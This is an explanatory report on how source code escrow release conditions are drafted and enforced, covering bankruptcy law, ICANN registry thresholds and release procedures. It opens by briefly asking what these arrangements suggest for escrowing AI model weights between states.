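# Release Conditions in Source Code Escrow: How They Are Written, Whether Courts Enforce Them, and What They Teach About Escrowing AI Weights Between States

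## What is source code escrow, and why does it depend on release conditions?

In source code escrow, a software company (the *vendor*) deposits the human-readable text of a program with a neutral third party (the *escrow agent*). The agent gives the text to the vendor's customer (the *licensee*) if an agreed event occurs, typically the vendor's insolvency or its failure to maintain the program. Lawyers call such an event a trigger, a release event or a *release condition*.

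Source code escrow began in the United States in the 1970s, along with the software industry, according to *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* (Štorha, 2020), a law thesis from Riga. Vendors sometimes use escrow to prove that they wrote a program or to give a lender security, but its most common purpose is to give a licensee access to the code in certain circumstances, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' guide to UK law. The licensee cannot access the deposited code until those circumstances arise, so the value of the arrangement depends heavily on how the parties have described them.

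### Source code and object code

Programmers write software as *source code*, text in a language such as C++ or Java that other programmers can read and change. A program called a compiler translates it into *object code*, the strings of ones and zeros that a processor can execute. A licensee normally receives only the object code and can do very little with it except run the program. Štorha explains that a programmer who has the source code can fix errors, look for malicious content or move the program to another type of computer without great trouble. All of this is extremely difficult with the object code alone.

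Raymond, who had earlier worked for an escrow company, compares object code to a finished dish and source code to its recipe in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007). A diner cannot work out the recipe from the dish, so the dish may be lost if the chef dies, but any skilled chef with the recipe can make it again. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a large program may also need particular compilers, libraries and settings to turn its source code into a working product. An escrow has to cover those as well.

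Vendors withhold source code partly because many treat it as a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects only while it remains confidential. A rival who obtained the code could build a competing product at almost no development cost. Confidentiality agreements offer only limited protection. EscrowTech's *Understanding Software and Technology Escrows* (2022), a guide from a company that sells escrow services, warns that once many licensees hold copies, a vendor can hardly ensure that none will reach a competitor. Raymond adds that keeping the code out of circulation is cheaper and more effective than suing people who misuse it.

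Vendors also have a commercial reason to withhold source code. A licensee without it has to go back to the vendor for repairs, upgrades and custom features, which, according to Out-Law, often earn the vendor more than the original licence did. So the vendor loses money if a licensee can maintain the program alone, even if it trusts that licensee never to leak the code.

The same dependence is a risk for the licensee. *Investing in business continuity* (2003), an article from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, describes what can happen when outside support fails. An error that nobody can repair may stop the licensee's operations, and the licensee may then break its contracts with third parties. A replacement may not exist, or may require new licence fees, consultants and training. A business that has paid for custom software may lose its whole investment if the developer abandons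 the work before delivery.

A country that relies on foreign AI can face a similar problem. *Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that, together with the software to run them, make up an AI model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of a developer's entire investment. A state that uses a model only as a service from abroad can lose it if the developer or the developer's government withdraws access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of access from having the weights, which can run under national control. The state might therefore want a copy of the weights in escrow.

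### The parties, the deposit and the two usual structures

Contracts may call the vendor the licensor, owner or depositor, and the licensee the beneficiary. The third party, the escrow agent, is generally a specialist company, such as EscrowTech in Utah or NCC in Manchester. It stores the material, may test it, and releases it under the terms of the agreement. It does not normally resolve disputes between the vendor and the licensee. Baldia notes in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* (2023), a practice note for lawyers who draft these contracts, that agents typically resist any liability for a release. Such an agent needs a release condition that it can apply without much judgment.

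The *deposit* should contain everything a competent programmer would need to run, maintain and modify the program without the vendor's help. Baldia lists the source code, object code, compilation instructions, build scripts, specifications, maintenance documents and third-party software. SCL would add the names and contact details of the engineers who wrote the program, which is sensible because they may be the only people who understand it. The vendor also has to update the deposit as the product changes. EscrowTech reports that vendors typically send updates every quarter, while Baldia gives the example of updates every 60 days for custom software still in development.

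Escrow agreements usually take one of two forms. In a three-party agreement, the vendor, one licensee and the agent sign the same contract, and the agent holds the deposit for that licensee alone. The contract defines the deposit, the release condition and what the licensee may do with the code after its release. Because the licensee is a party, it can enforce the agreement directly. Štorha considers this form best suited to large custom-built programs, which would be slow and expensive to replace.

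Under a master agreement, the vendor and the agent sign one contract, and a single deposit serves many licensees, who join later. In EscrowTech's version, each new licensee signs a registration form with the vendor, which can set a separate release condition for that licensee. NCC's licensees sign a confirmation agreement that makes them parties to the main contract. EscrowTech also offers a version without individual forms. The vendor sends in a list of beneficiaries, each new list replaces the last, and on release the code goes to whoever is on the current list. This saves paperwork, but a licensee's place in the escrow then depends on the vendor's record-keeping.

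The law firm Morgan Lewis warns customers of another weakness in master agreements. The vendor may have settled the terms with the agent long before a particular licensee came along, and the master agreement may define a release event differently from the licence. A licensee could negotiate a generous release condition in its licence and then find that the agent follows a stricter one in the master agreement. Morgan Lewis advises customers to read the escrow agreement first and have it amended where necessary, although a licensee who wants a separate deposit may have to pay for it.

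### How it differs from an escrow of money or deeds

People have long used escrow for other kinds of property. In a house sale, for instance, the buyer may deposit the purchase money with an agent, who pays the seller once the title is in order. This works because the depositor gives up control. Štorha, drawing on the older legal literature, describes a classical escrow as one in which the depositor surrenders dominion over the property and neither side can exert rights over it while the agent holds it. Once the condition occurs, the agent completes the exchange, and a depositor who has changed their mind cannot stop it.

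A software vendor gives up much less. It deposits a copy of the code, keeps the original and the copyright, and goes on selling and changing the program. Under some agreements the escrow company owns the disks the code arrives on, but it acquires no intellectual property in their contents. Release doesn't transfer ownership to the licensee either. According to SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment*, the licensee usually gets permission to use the code for limited maintenance purposes. If the agreement ends without a release, the escrow company returns the deposit to the vendor or, under some contracts, destroys it.

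The vendor often keeps a right to object as well. When a licensee requests the code, the agent notifies the vendor. If the vendor objects in time, which many contracts call giving a *contrary instruction*, the agent normally keeps the deposit until the parties settle the dispute or a tribunal decides it. The vendor can therefore delay release for as long as the dispute lasts, unless the parties have agreed on a faster procedure. In the procedures that EscrowTech and Baldia describe, the agent releases the code if the vendor does not object within the time allowed. Štorha's claim that standard agreements require the vendor's explicit permission before any release therefore seems too strong.

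Continued ownership matters most when the vendor fails. If the vendor still owns the code in the agent's vault, the vendor's creditors also have an interest in it.

### The vocabulary of bankruptcy

When a vendor files for bankruptcy in the United States, the filing creates an *estate* that includes the company's property "wherever located and by whomever held", under the U.S. Code's *Property of the estate* (2011). The estate can therefore include the vendor's rights in code that an escrow agent holds. A *trustee* manages the estate for creditors. In a chapter 11 case, the usual form of business reorganisation, the company itself generally fills this role as "debtor in possession", as the legal handbook *Executory Contracts and Unexpired Leases* notes. The filing also triggers the *automatic stay*. U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* defines this as an injunction that halts lawsuits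 and collection activity against the debtor. The stay also covers attempts to take property from the estate, so a licensee who demands the code after the filing may violate the stay.

Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee, with the court's approval, assume or reject the vendor's *executory contracts*, which are contracts under which both sides still have duties to perform. Software licences often qualify, because the vendor still owes maintenance and the licensee still owes confidentiality. *Assumption* means keeping the contract and performing it, and the trustee must first cure most existing defaults or give adequate assurance of a prompt cure. *Rejection* means no longer performing it, which the statute treats as a breach. If the rejected contract is a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) limits the harm to the licensee.

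An *ipso facto clause* is a contract term that takes effect because a party is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Once a bankruptcy case has begun, Section 365(e)(1) bars anyone from terminating or modifying an executory contract, or a right or obligation under it, solely because of such a clause. The rule has exceptions, but it threatens any escrow agreement that names the vendor's bankruptcy as its release condition.

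### Broad conditions and narrow ones

The vendor wants a narrow release condition, and the licensee wants a broad one. A broad condition puts the vendor's main asset, its source code, at risk and gives the licensee leverage in ordinary disputes about support. A narrow condition protects the vendor, but the licensee may never be able to get the code, however badly the software fails.

If an escrow agreement calls for release whenever the vendor "fails to provide adequate support", a hospital whose scheduling program has contained a serious error for two months has a fair case for demanding the code. Even if the hospital doesn't want the code, it could mention the clause when the annual support fee comes up for renewal, and a small vendor with one valuable product would have to take that seriously. Raymond reports that licensees often see escrow as leverage over vendors whose support disappoints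 them, and that this is partly why vendors are reluctant to enter escrows.

Suppose instead that the agreement allows release only if the vendor has gone out of business and no successor has taken over its support obligations. The vendor in this example is still trading, so the condition is not met. The hospital is left with a program that does not work and cannot get the source code to fix it, despite the escrow fees it has paid.

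Wrongful release and wrongful refusal both do harm, and a wrongful release is particularly hard to reverse. An arbitrator can order a licensee to return the code and pay damages, but cannot make its programmers forget what they have read. A wrongful refusal can in principle be reversed, since the agent still has the deposit. In practice, the licensee has to run its business on faulty software until someone rules in its favour, and by then it may have bought a replacement.

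The negotiating positions that SCL compares reflect these fears. A vendor will typically offer release on insolvency or on breach of its maintenance duties, and will ask for a right to challenge any request. A licensee will ask for as many release events as it can get, sometimes including events that are likely but have not yet happened, and will want the vendor to have little or no right of challenge. The vendor's narrower list also has a legal defect, because the rule against ipso facto clauses may make the insolvency trigger unenforceable.

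How far this undermines escrow is disputed. Štorha concludes that such agreements rarely serve their purpose and do not seem to be a viable protection against a vendor's bankruptcy. Her "rarely" is a legal judgment based on statutes, cases and standard contract terms, not a count of actual releases. EscrowTech, which sells escrow services, presents escrow as an answer to the same danger.

Which side gets its preferred wording depends mostly on bargaining power. According to Out-Law, a vendor like Microsoft would not put its off-the-shelf products into escrow for its millions of users. It adds that a developer is more likely to agree if it is writing a custom program or expects large fees from a single customer. Raymond likewise finds that the pressure to accept escrow is greatest when a large firm buys from a small one. But licensees who could insist on better terms do not always do so. SCL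 complains that customers frequently leave escrow until the last hours of a negotiation and then sign the vendor's standard form.

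## Which events do agreements name as release conditions?

The escrow agent does not normally choose the release conditions. EscrowTech leaves them to the vendor and the licensee, and its examples are the vendor going out of business, becoming bankrupt or breaching its maintenance obligations. Lawyers' models list more conditions. Baldia gives six common events: failure to perform the contract, abandonment of the product, loss of key staff, business failure, transfer of rights in the code, and change of control. Raymond quotes an older model, a 1992 working draft from a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA never approved the draft, and Raymond, writing in 2007, found no later version.

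Some of these events are much easier to prove than others. A bankruptcy petition is a dated public document, while the parties can argue for months about whether a vendor's support is adequate. The events that are easiest to prove often have the least to do with whether the software still works.

### The vendor's financial failure

The ABA draft releases the code permanently if the vendor "becomes insolvent", admits that it is insolvent, or "admits a general inability to pay its debts as they become due". Baldia's equivalent applies when the vendor "is declared insolvent". A company can be insolvent because it owes more than it owns, or because it cannot pay its bills on time. A young software company funded by loans may owe more than it owns for years while still paying its bills and supporting its customers. If the contract does not define "insolvent", the ABA wording might give such a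 company's licensees a claim to its code. Baldia's wording makes this less likely because somebody has to declare the insolvency, but it leaves open whether that must be a court.

Most evidence of insolvency is in the vendor's accounts and bank statements, which a private company usually has no duty to show a customer. A written admission is easier to prove, which is presumably why the ABA's drafters included it, but a vendor in financial trouble has good reason not to write one. The licensee may therefore be unable to prove insolvency until the vendor files for bankruptcy.

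The ABA draft makes a bankruptcy filing a separate condition, which is met at once if the vendor files. If creditors file an involuntary petition against the vendor, the condition is met only if the petition "is not dismissed within sixty (60) days". The delay helps protect a healthy vendor from losing its code over a weak petition. But if a court takes 90 days to dismiss a baseless petition, the licensee becomes entitled to the code on day 60, and the draft makes that release permanent.

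Other wordings treat involuntary petitions differently. An article by Rothschild, which Raymond quotes, recommends release on a filing "by or against" the vendor, with no waiting period. Baldia's phrase "files for bankruptcy" seems to exclude petitions filed by creditors. Raymond quotes Kutten, who reprinted the ABA draft, as saying that many agreements also name the appointment of a trustee and an assignment of the vendor's assets for the benefit of its creditors.

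The escrow agent can check a bankruptcy filing in the court's records without asking either side, which is a great advantage in a release condition. But a filing does not show that support has stopped. A vendor in chapter 11 may keep its engineers and repair faults as before, and its licensees would still have a contractual claim to the code, if the law lets that claim take effect. Raymond suggests that vendors may nonetheless prefer bankruptcy as the only condition, because a vendor that is liquidating may care less about secrecy and one that is reorganising may expect to defeat the clause in court.

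"Ceasing business" is closer to what the licensee fears, although harder to prove. Baldia's wording covers a vendor that "ceases doing business" or stops operating as a going concern. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, uses a broader version. It requires each company that runs a top-level domain, such as .com, to keep a copy of its registration data in escrow. Its *Registry Agreement* (2026) for the new domain .web allows release if the operator has "ceased to conduct its business in the ordinary course". That covers a company that has dismissed its staff and is selling its furniture, even though it may still be doing some business.

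A licensee can judge whether a vendor has closed only from outside signs, such as unanswered calls or a missing website, and these can mislead. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reports that ICANN spent months in 2019 unable to reach anyone at Asia Green IT System, which ran five top-level domains. The company still held its contracts more than four years later. A vendor that merges into its buyer may cease to exist as a company while the same engineers keep supporting the program, so a careful draft also requires, before release, that no successor has taken over the support.

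### A change of owner

A licensee chooses a vendor partly for its engineers and its record, but a sale can transfer the software to a new owner. Raymond quotes two bankruptcy lawyers, Primoff and Weinberger, who warn that the results could be disastrous if the new owner is unable or unwilling to meet the previous owner's obligations.

A transfer condition covers a sale of the software itself. In Baldia's version, the code is released if the vendor has transferred rights in the deposited material to a third party and the transfer prevents the vendor from performing its obligations. The second requirement stops a harmless transfer, such as one between two companies in the same group, from releasing the code, but it also gives the licensee more to prove. The sale contract shows who took on which duties, but the vendor and the buyer hold it, and the licensee may learn of the sale only when an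 invoice arrives under a new name.

Baldia's wording may also fail to cover a buyer that repairs the program competently but sends no further deposits to the agent. It is then arguable whether the transfer has "prevented" the vendor from performing, and in two years the code in escrow may be too old to be useful. A more direct condition would release the code if the buyer has not signed the escrow agreement within, say, 30 days of the transfer. The agent could apply that rule easily by checking whether it had the buyer's signature. It would still need to know that a transfer had happened, so the contract should require the vendor to report one.

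A change-of-control condition covers the sale of the vendor rather than the software. Baldia gives the example of a sale of all or substantially all of the vendor's stock or assets. Unlike her transfer condition, this one does not require harm to the licensee. If a larger company buys a struggling vendor and doubles its support staff, the licensees can demand the code even though they now have less need for it. Vendors have good reason to resist the clause, because a buyer may lower its offer or withdraw if it learns that the purchase will release the source code to every licensee.

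Whether a change of control triggers release depends on how the contract defines control. A definition based on the sale of most of the stock is simple to apply, but it misses an investor who buys 30 per cent and a right to appoint the management. ICANN's agreement for .web defines control much more broadly, though it uses the definition to identify affiliated companies, not to release data. It covers the power to direct management or policies, directly or indirectly, whether through shares, a board seat, a contract or a credit arrangement. Under that definition, a bank with strict loan terms might acquire control without buying any shares. Neither definition covers a rival that hires the vendor's engineers without acquiring the company.

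Some licensees want a narrower condition that releases the code only if one of their competitors buys the vendor. Baldia does not list this among the common events, but the concern is reasonable. An airline whose scheduling program now belongs to another airline may expect slow repairs, and its support requests would reveal details of its operations to a rival. To obtain the code, the airline would have to prove both the change of control and that the buyer competes with it. Public announcements will often identify the buyer, but whether it is a competitor is more open to dispute if it is a conglomerate with one small airline, or an investment fund that owns part of one. A list of named competitors, updated each year, would prevent most of these disputes, although it would miss new rivals. Release would solve only part of the problem, because the competitor would still own the copyright and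 the airline would still need its own programmers.

### Breach and abandoned support

Lawyers have long advised licensees to name the failure of the software or its support as a release condition in its own right. Raymond quotes Warden and Mansour, who recommended in 1986 that parties tie release to the program's performance and the developer's response to defects. In 1988, Sherman and Berck reasoned that if the real problem with a vendor's bankruptcy is the loss of maintenance, the contract should name that loss as the condition. They were trying to get around bankruptcy law, but their advice is at least as useful when the vendor never goes bankrupt.

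The usual form is an uncured breach. Baldia's version applies when the vendor materially fails to perform its obligations under the development, licence or support agreement. She advises vendors to limit this to "material" breaches that affect the licensee's ability to access or use the software as intended, and to insist on a cure period, usually 30 days. The limit is sensible because, without it, a vendor that named a customer in an advertisement without permission might have to hand over its source code even if the software worked well.

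A licensee relying on breach has to prove that the vendor owed a particular duty and failed to perform it, that the failure was material, and that the cure period ended without a remedy. The licensee will have its own record of faults and complaints, but the vendor has the engineering records that show what it tried and when. If the contract promises only "reasonable efforts" to repair faults, those records may show that the vendor kept its promise even though the program still does not work. A vendor can also let the same fault return every two months without ever having an uncured breach, by repairing it on day 29 of a 30-day cure period each time.

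Abandonment is a different condition because it does not require the vendor to have broken a promise. In Baldia's list, it occurs when the vendor discontinues "any sales, licenses or support" of the product. This wording strongly favours licensees. Read literally, it would release the code when the vendor stops selling to new customers, even if it has promised existing ones another ten years of maintenance. A vendor should ask to delete "sales" and "licenses". It should also ask what "any support" means, since a vendor could end weekend telephone support without abandoning the product.

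The best evidence of abandonment is a public notice that support will end on a given date. Many vendors publish one because they want customers to move to a newer product. A gradual decline is harder to prove, since the vendor may still answer every message while employing fewer engineers and releasing no new versions. It can also argue that a mature program needs little work.

Baldia's staffing condition is meant to catch such a decline early. It applies when the vendor lays off a significant portion of the staff who develop or support the software. Raymond mentions an even broader version, which applies when the vendor's key engineers are no longer available. The vendor holds the main evidence, its personnel records, so the licensee will usually be relying on rumours and social media profiles. "Lays off" does not cover engineers who resign or move to another product at the vendor's direction,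 although teams commonly disappear in these ways. The condition may also release the code when a vendor replaces its own staff with a competent contractor. It would be a poor sole release condition, but it could reasonably entitle the licensee to an explanation or a fresh test of the deposit.

### A product retired by a solvent vendor

Suppose a profitable vendor sells six programs, and a medical laboratory uses one of them to track blood samples. The laboratory buys maintenance one year at a time, and the current year ends on 31 August. On 1 March the vendor announces that it will retire the program and will not renew any maintenance contract. It offers the laboratory a newer product, which would cost twice as much and take a year to install. On 10 September, after a routine update to the laboratory's computers, the program starts printing labels with the wrong patient's name. The vendor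 replies that it no longer supports the program.

If the escrow agreement allows release only when the vendor "ceases business", the laboratory gets nothing, like the hospital whose vendor was still trading. A condition based on insolvency or a bankruptcy filing fails for the same reason.

A condition based on breach may also fail. The vendor promised maintenance until 31 August and provided it. By 10 September it owed the laboratory no repairs, so it broke no promise by refusing one. The ABA draft has a similar weakness because it allows release only for events that occur "during the Maintenance Period". If that phrase means the period for which the vendor has agreed to provide maintenance, a vendor could end the licensee's escrow rights by declining to renew.

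A draft that releases the code when the vendor "ceases to maintain the software" does much better. It depends on what the vendor does, regardless of its duties, and the announcement of 1 March is strong evidence. The vendor might still argue that "the software" includes the newer product, which it maintains, or that it continues to publish old instructions and security advice. The laboratory would also have to wait until September to make its request, although it has known since March what would happen. By then the vendor may have reassigned the engineers who could explain the code.

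Both problems have fairly simple solutions. The draft can define the software as the version the licensee is running, and maintenance as the correction of faults. It can also make the vendor's announcement of an end date a release condition, with the code released perhaps 90 days before that date. The laboratory would then have the code by early June, and almost three months to learn it while the vendor's staff were still available. The vendor will object, fairly, that its current products probably share code with the retired one. Strict limits on who may see the code and what they may do with it are a better answer than making the laboratory wait for a failure.

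The measurable draft might read: "the vendor has not corrected a critical fault within 30 days after the licensee reports it in writing, whether or not the vendor then owes maintenance." If the laboratory reports the labels on 10 September, it can request the code after 10 October. Both sides have the dated report, which is unusually good evidence. Without the final clause, the vendor could again answer that its duties ended in August.

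Even when a release condition uses numbers, the parties need to agree on which faults count as critical. A definition by effect ("the program assigns a sample to the wrong patient") is better than an adjective such as "serious". The parties should also settle who bears the risk if the fault lies in the laboratory's own computers, and whether a workaround stops the 30-day period. Otherwise a vendor could send a small, useless patch on day 29 and claim that the 30 days begin again.

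The measurable draft can also release the code when it shouldn't, or release it too late. A conscientious vendor with five engineers working on a very difficult fault may need 45 days to fix it, and the laboratory would be entitled to the code even though the vendor was doing all it could. A retired program, on the other hand, may run for two years without a critical fault. During that time the laboratory could not get the code or prepare to maintain it, and when a fault came it would have to wait another 30 days with unreliable labels.

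The laboratory would therefore do best with two conditions, either of which would release the code: an announced or actual end to fault correction for its version, and a critical fault left unrepaired for a set number of days. The first covers a planned retirement, and the second covers a vendor that says it still supports the program but does not repair it. For software this critical, 30 days is probably too long. Ten might be better, with an extension if the vendor can show that a repair is close.

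### Numerical triggers for internet registries

ICANN has used numerical triggers for years. The registry operator, the company that runs a top-level domain, keeps the database of every name registered in that domain. Under the .web agreement, which ICANN signed with VeriSign in July 2026, the operator must send an escrow agent a full copy of this data every Sunday and at least the changes on each of the other six days. ICANN is the beneficiary. The deposit is data rather than source code, but its purpose is the same as in software escrow.

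The agreement sets these emergency thresholds:

| Function | What it does | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DNS service | Directs users to the right internet address | 4 hours of total downtime in a week |
| DNSSEC | Lets computers check that the address is genuine | 4 hours in a week |
| EPP | Lets retailers register and change names | 24 hours in a week |
| RDAP, formerly Whois | Lets the public look up registration data | 24 hours in a week |
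| Data escrow | Keeps a current copy of the database | Any of several listed release criteria |

ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), the template for other new domains, has the same hourly limits.

The .web agreement also defines how to measure downtime. Test computers around the world query the DNS service every minute, and the service counts as down when at least 51 per cent of them find it unavailable. If fewer than 20 are working, ICANN discards the result. The service levels make no allowance for planned maintenance, and the operator may not give the test computers special treatment. ICANN contacts the operator once downtime reaches a tenth of an emergency threshold (24 minutes for DNS). ICANN therefore collects the evidence itself, whereas a software licensee often depends on the vendor for it.

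ICANN can also demand release when deposits are late or faulty. If the agent has not confirmed a deposit within five days of its due date, ICANN can give notice, and it can demand release after another seven days without confirmation. It can also do so if five weekday or Saturday deposits are missing or faulty within 30 days and the operator does not correct them within seven days of a notice. Counting repeated failures would also cover a software vendor that keeps breaching its agreement and cures each breach just before the deadline. The more traditional release conditions include bankruptcy, insolvency and the end of ordinary business. In each case the agent acts on ICANN's written statement that the event has occurred, and must make the data available within 24 hours.

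Reaching a downtime threshold does not automatically remove the operator. One part of the agreement provides that it "would cause" an emergency transition, but another provides that ICANN "may designate" a temporary operator, and ICANN has treated the decision as its own. *GDD Response to EBERO questions* (Chan, 2017) gives ICANN's answer to a policy group that had asked about the programme's use. Registries had reached or exceeded a threshold 27 times, and ICANN had never appointed an emergency operator. In every case its technical staff were already working with the registry, and many of the domains had no registered names. Where there were names to protect, ICANN judged that helping to repair the service was less disruptive than moving it. The true number of failures may have been higher because, as a member of the group pointed out, ICANN was not yet testing EPP.

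The first takeover came later that year, when ICANN (2017) designated an emergency operator for .wed, a domain for couples planning weddings. It was still the only one in May 2021, according to ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021). Domain Incite has since reported the takeover of .desi in 2023 and then of Asia Green IT System's five domains, bringing the total to at least seven. These takeovers did not necessarily use the escrowed copy, because the outgoing operator must also hand over its data directly.

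ICANN has repeatedly used its discretion to spare some operators. Domain Incite reports that the public look-up service for .gdn was down for longer than permitted in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and then for about 36 hours in a later incident. ICANN sent breach notices in the last two cases but did not take over the domain. This restraint may well have been right, since the domain names could work while the look-up service was down. But the precise limits on downtime did not provide the certainty a licensee might want, because ICANN could still decide whether to act once they were exceeded.

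The .wed case also shows that people can meet a numerical trigger on purpose. The operator's contract with the company that ran its systems had expired. Domain Incite heard from several sources that somebody then deliberately switched off the look-up service to reach the 24-hour threshold and bring in the emergency operator. ICANN knew of the plan, and the choice of service was considerate, because losing look-ups would hurt users much less than losing the domain names. A less cooperative operator could use the exact threshold to avoid a takeover by keeping EPP offline for 23 hours every week, which would breach its monthly service level but never reach the emergency threshold.

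## What happens between a request for release and the release itself?

A licensee that requests the code may receive it within weeks if the vendor does not object, but a dispute can last more than a year.

### The usual procedure

Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) published a typical agreement in its meeting papers. It is a standard three-party form from Iron Mountain, a US escrow agent, partly filled in for IGT, a software supplier to the state police's video gaming division. Iron Mountain's escrow business has since been sold twice. NCC Group bought it in June 2021 and later renamed its own escrow business Escode, which the private equity firm TDR Capital (2026) acquired in May 2026.

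Under the Iron Mountain form, the licensee sends the agent a written request. If US export controls apply to the deposit, the licensee must also certify that the release would comply with them. The agent has five business days to notify the vendor, and the vendor then has 20 business days to deliver contrary instructions. If none arrive in time, the agent may release the code once the parties have paid any undisputed fees.

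Other agreements allow more or less time to object. Baldia gives 30 days as the usual period. Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* includes eleven contracts with Iron Mountain's clause, of which ten allow ten business days and one allows fifteen. Escode's standard terms allow 14 days, one of its staff told O'Connell (2024, *Software escrow*).

Because silence leads to release, a vendor that has closed down cannot block its licensees by failing to answer. Under the Iron Mountain form, a correctly addressed notice counts even if nobody collects it, and the 20 days run from the date of mailing. A vendor still in business that moves office and forgets to tell the agent could therefore lose control of its code without hearing of the request.

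A vendor that does receive the notice can easily object. It needs only to state, on company letterhead and with an authorised signature, that the release condition has not occurred or that it has cured the problem. It doesn't have to give evidence or reasons. *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), an article on EscrowTech's website, reports that vendors usually do not object, presumably because the licensee is right or because nobody is left at the vendor to care. The article gives no figures, and a solvent vendor in a bitter argument with a customer has good reason to object.

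Once the vendor has objected, the Iron Mountain form allows release only if both sides instruct the agent to release the code, the vendor withdraws its objection, the licensee wins the dispute, or a court orders it. Under Escode's terms, the licensee must start the dispute procedure to get the code. Iron Mountain can end the agreement if its undisputed fees remain unpaid 30 days after it gives notice, so a licensee should be ready to pay the vendor's share during a long dispute.

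### Why the agent does not decide who is right

Under the Iron Mountain form, the agent has no duty to "inquire into the truth of, or evaluate the merit of" what either side tells it. The agent checks whether the right person signed the document and whether it arrived on time, but not whether the vendor's last patch worked.

The price list largely explains this. A deposit account with one licensee cost $2,000 a year, plus a setup fee. That would not pay for the agent to hear evidence from two teams of engineers, and the agent would face a lawsuit from whichever side it ruled against. The form caps most claims against the agent at one year's fees, but the cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which an angry vendor would probably allege. Following a mechanical rule is much safer for the agent.

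If two parties still both claim the deposit or send the agent conflicting orders, the agent can start an *interpleader*, a court case in which the holder of disputed property asks the court to decide who should have it. The Iron Mountain form lets the agent do this whenever it chooses. Baldia adds that an agent may hand the deposit to the court or arbitrator, or to someone they select. The vendor and the licensee split the agent's costs, and if they sue each other, the winner can recover its share and its legal fees from the loser. An interpleader protects the agent, but it doesn't necessarily get the licensee the deposit any sooner.

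Agents generally prefer arbitration to court. In the Iron Mountain form, each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a single arbitrator to settle the dispute in Boston. The form limits briefs to ten pages and the hearing to two days, but it sets no deadline for choosing the arbitrator or for the decision, so the process may still be slow.

The licence can cause further delay if it names a different forum. Štorha warns that an ordinary civil court may then decide whether a release condition has occurred. The licence and the escrow agreement can also conflict over access to the code itself, which *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements* (2015) discusses in connection with the English case FilmFlex v Piksel.

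### Release by agreement

The vendor and the licensee can avoid these steps by signing joint instructions to the agent. Nobody then has to prove that a release condition has occurred, so a licensee with a weak legal case may still obtain the code. Escode's *Please release my software escrow* (2018) ranks joint instruction third among the reasons for release, after lack of support and bankruptcy.

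A vendor might agree because it wants to stop supporting an old product without facing a claim for damages. It might also sell the licensee a right to the code. The parties can add terms that the escrow agreement lacks, such as two weeks of help from the vendor's engineers, which may be worth more to the licensee than the build instructions.

In 2025, the parties settled 52 per cent of the American Arbitration Association's business cases before an award, according to its *Commercial Dispute Resolution* page. That figure covers disputes of every kind, and an escrow settlement might provide a refund or a repair instead of the code. The terms will also depend on which side can wait longer, usually the vendor.

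### Demand release

Some agreements instead provide for *demand release*, in which the agent hands over the code as soon as the licensee states that a release condition has occurred. The vendor can object only afterwards, by suing or going to arbitration, and can ask for an order returning the code to escrow. If the vendor wins, it can generally recover its expenses, including legal fees, according to *The Purpose of Software Escrow*.

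ICANN's arrangement for internet registries works much like this. But ICANN has little interest in competing with a registry, whereas a software licensee may be a potential competitor or employ contractors who also work for one.

Under the usual procedure, the licensee bears the harm from delay, even when its request is justified, whereas under demand release the vendor bears the harm from a mistaken or dishonest request. *The Purpose of Software Escrow* argues that vendors should not overstate this danger, because the licensee remains bound by strict limits on using and disclosing the code. Those limits do give the vendor a good legal claim, but the claim may not help much if the code has already leaked or the licensee cannot pay damages.

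The better choice depends partly on what share of requests are justified. Suppose nine in ten are, and vendors would object to every request. Demand release then does less harm overall unless a wrongful release is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful delay. It easily could be for a small vendor with a single product. Demand release would probably also lower the share of justified requests, because licensees would be tempted to make weaker claims if they could get the code simply by asking.

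An older NCC contract, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Release Events Clause in Contracts*, combines the two approaches. If the vendor enters liquidation or stops trading, an officer of the licensee swears a declaration and supplies supporting documents, and NCC releases the code without waiting for an objection. If the licensee alleges poor maintenance, the vendor has 14 days to send a counter-notice. The vendor thus gets time to object only where the facts are most open to argument. One customer's version gave the vendor 14 days for every release condition, which removed this advantage.

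### How long a release can take

In a variation on the medical laboratory example, the vendor still owes the laboratory maintenance. On day 0 the laboratory reports that the program is printing labels with the wrong patient's name, and the vendor fails to repair it. The licence contains the two cure periods from Amazon's contract with the software company Exari, which Judge Pechman quotes in *Exari Systems, Inc. et al v. Amazon Corporate LLC*. The breach must last more than 30 days, and it must continue for 30 days after the licensee gives written notice that it intends to invoke the release clause.

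The table below uses the time limits in the Iron Mountain form. It assumes that the laboratory acts as soon as it can, that the agent and the vendor use all the time they are allowed, and that there are no public holidays. It also assumes that the arbitration starts immediately and takes six months.

| Step | Vendor objects | Vendor does not object | Demand release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports the fault | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
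| First cure period ends, and laboratory gives notice of intent | Day 31 | Day 31 | Day 31 |
| Second cure period ends, and laboratory requests the code | Day 61 | Day 61 | Day 61 |
| Agent notifies the vendor | Day 68 | Day 68 | No waiting period |
| Objection period ends | Day 96 | Day 96 | No waiting period |
| Laboratory receives the code | About day 279, after winning the arbitration | Day 96 | Day 61 |

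The laboratory waits more than three months even if the vendor never replies, and more than nine if the vendor objects. The longer figure assumes a six-month arbitration, which is optimistic. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a leading arbitration body, sets six months as the timetable for expedited cases, but DWF's *What the 2025 ICC statistics really tell us* reports that only 65 per cent of expedited awards in 2025 arrived on or around that schedule. The median ICC case that ended in a final award took 23 months, according to Mondaq.

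The Iron Mountain form adopts the rules of the American Arbitration Association, where the median time to an award in 2025 was 18.7 months for business claims above $1 million. At that speed, the laboratory would wait almost 22 months in all. A court might take longer. The American Arbitration Association's *2024 B2B Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) puts the time to trial in US federal district courts at 31.6 months, though the association has an interest in making arbitration look faster. If the vendor files for bankruptcy in the meantime, the automatic stay may add further delay.

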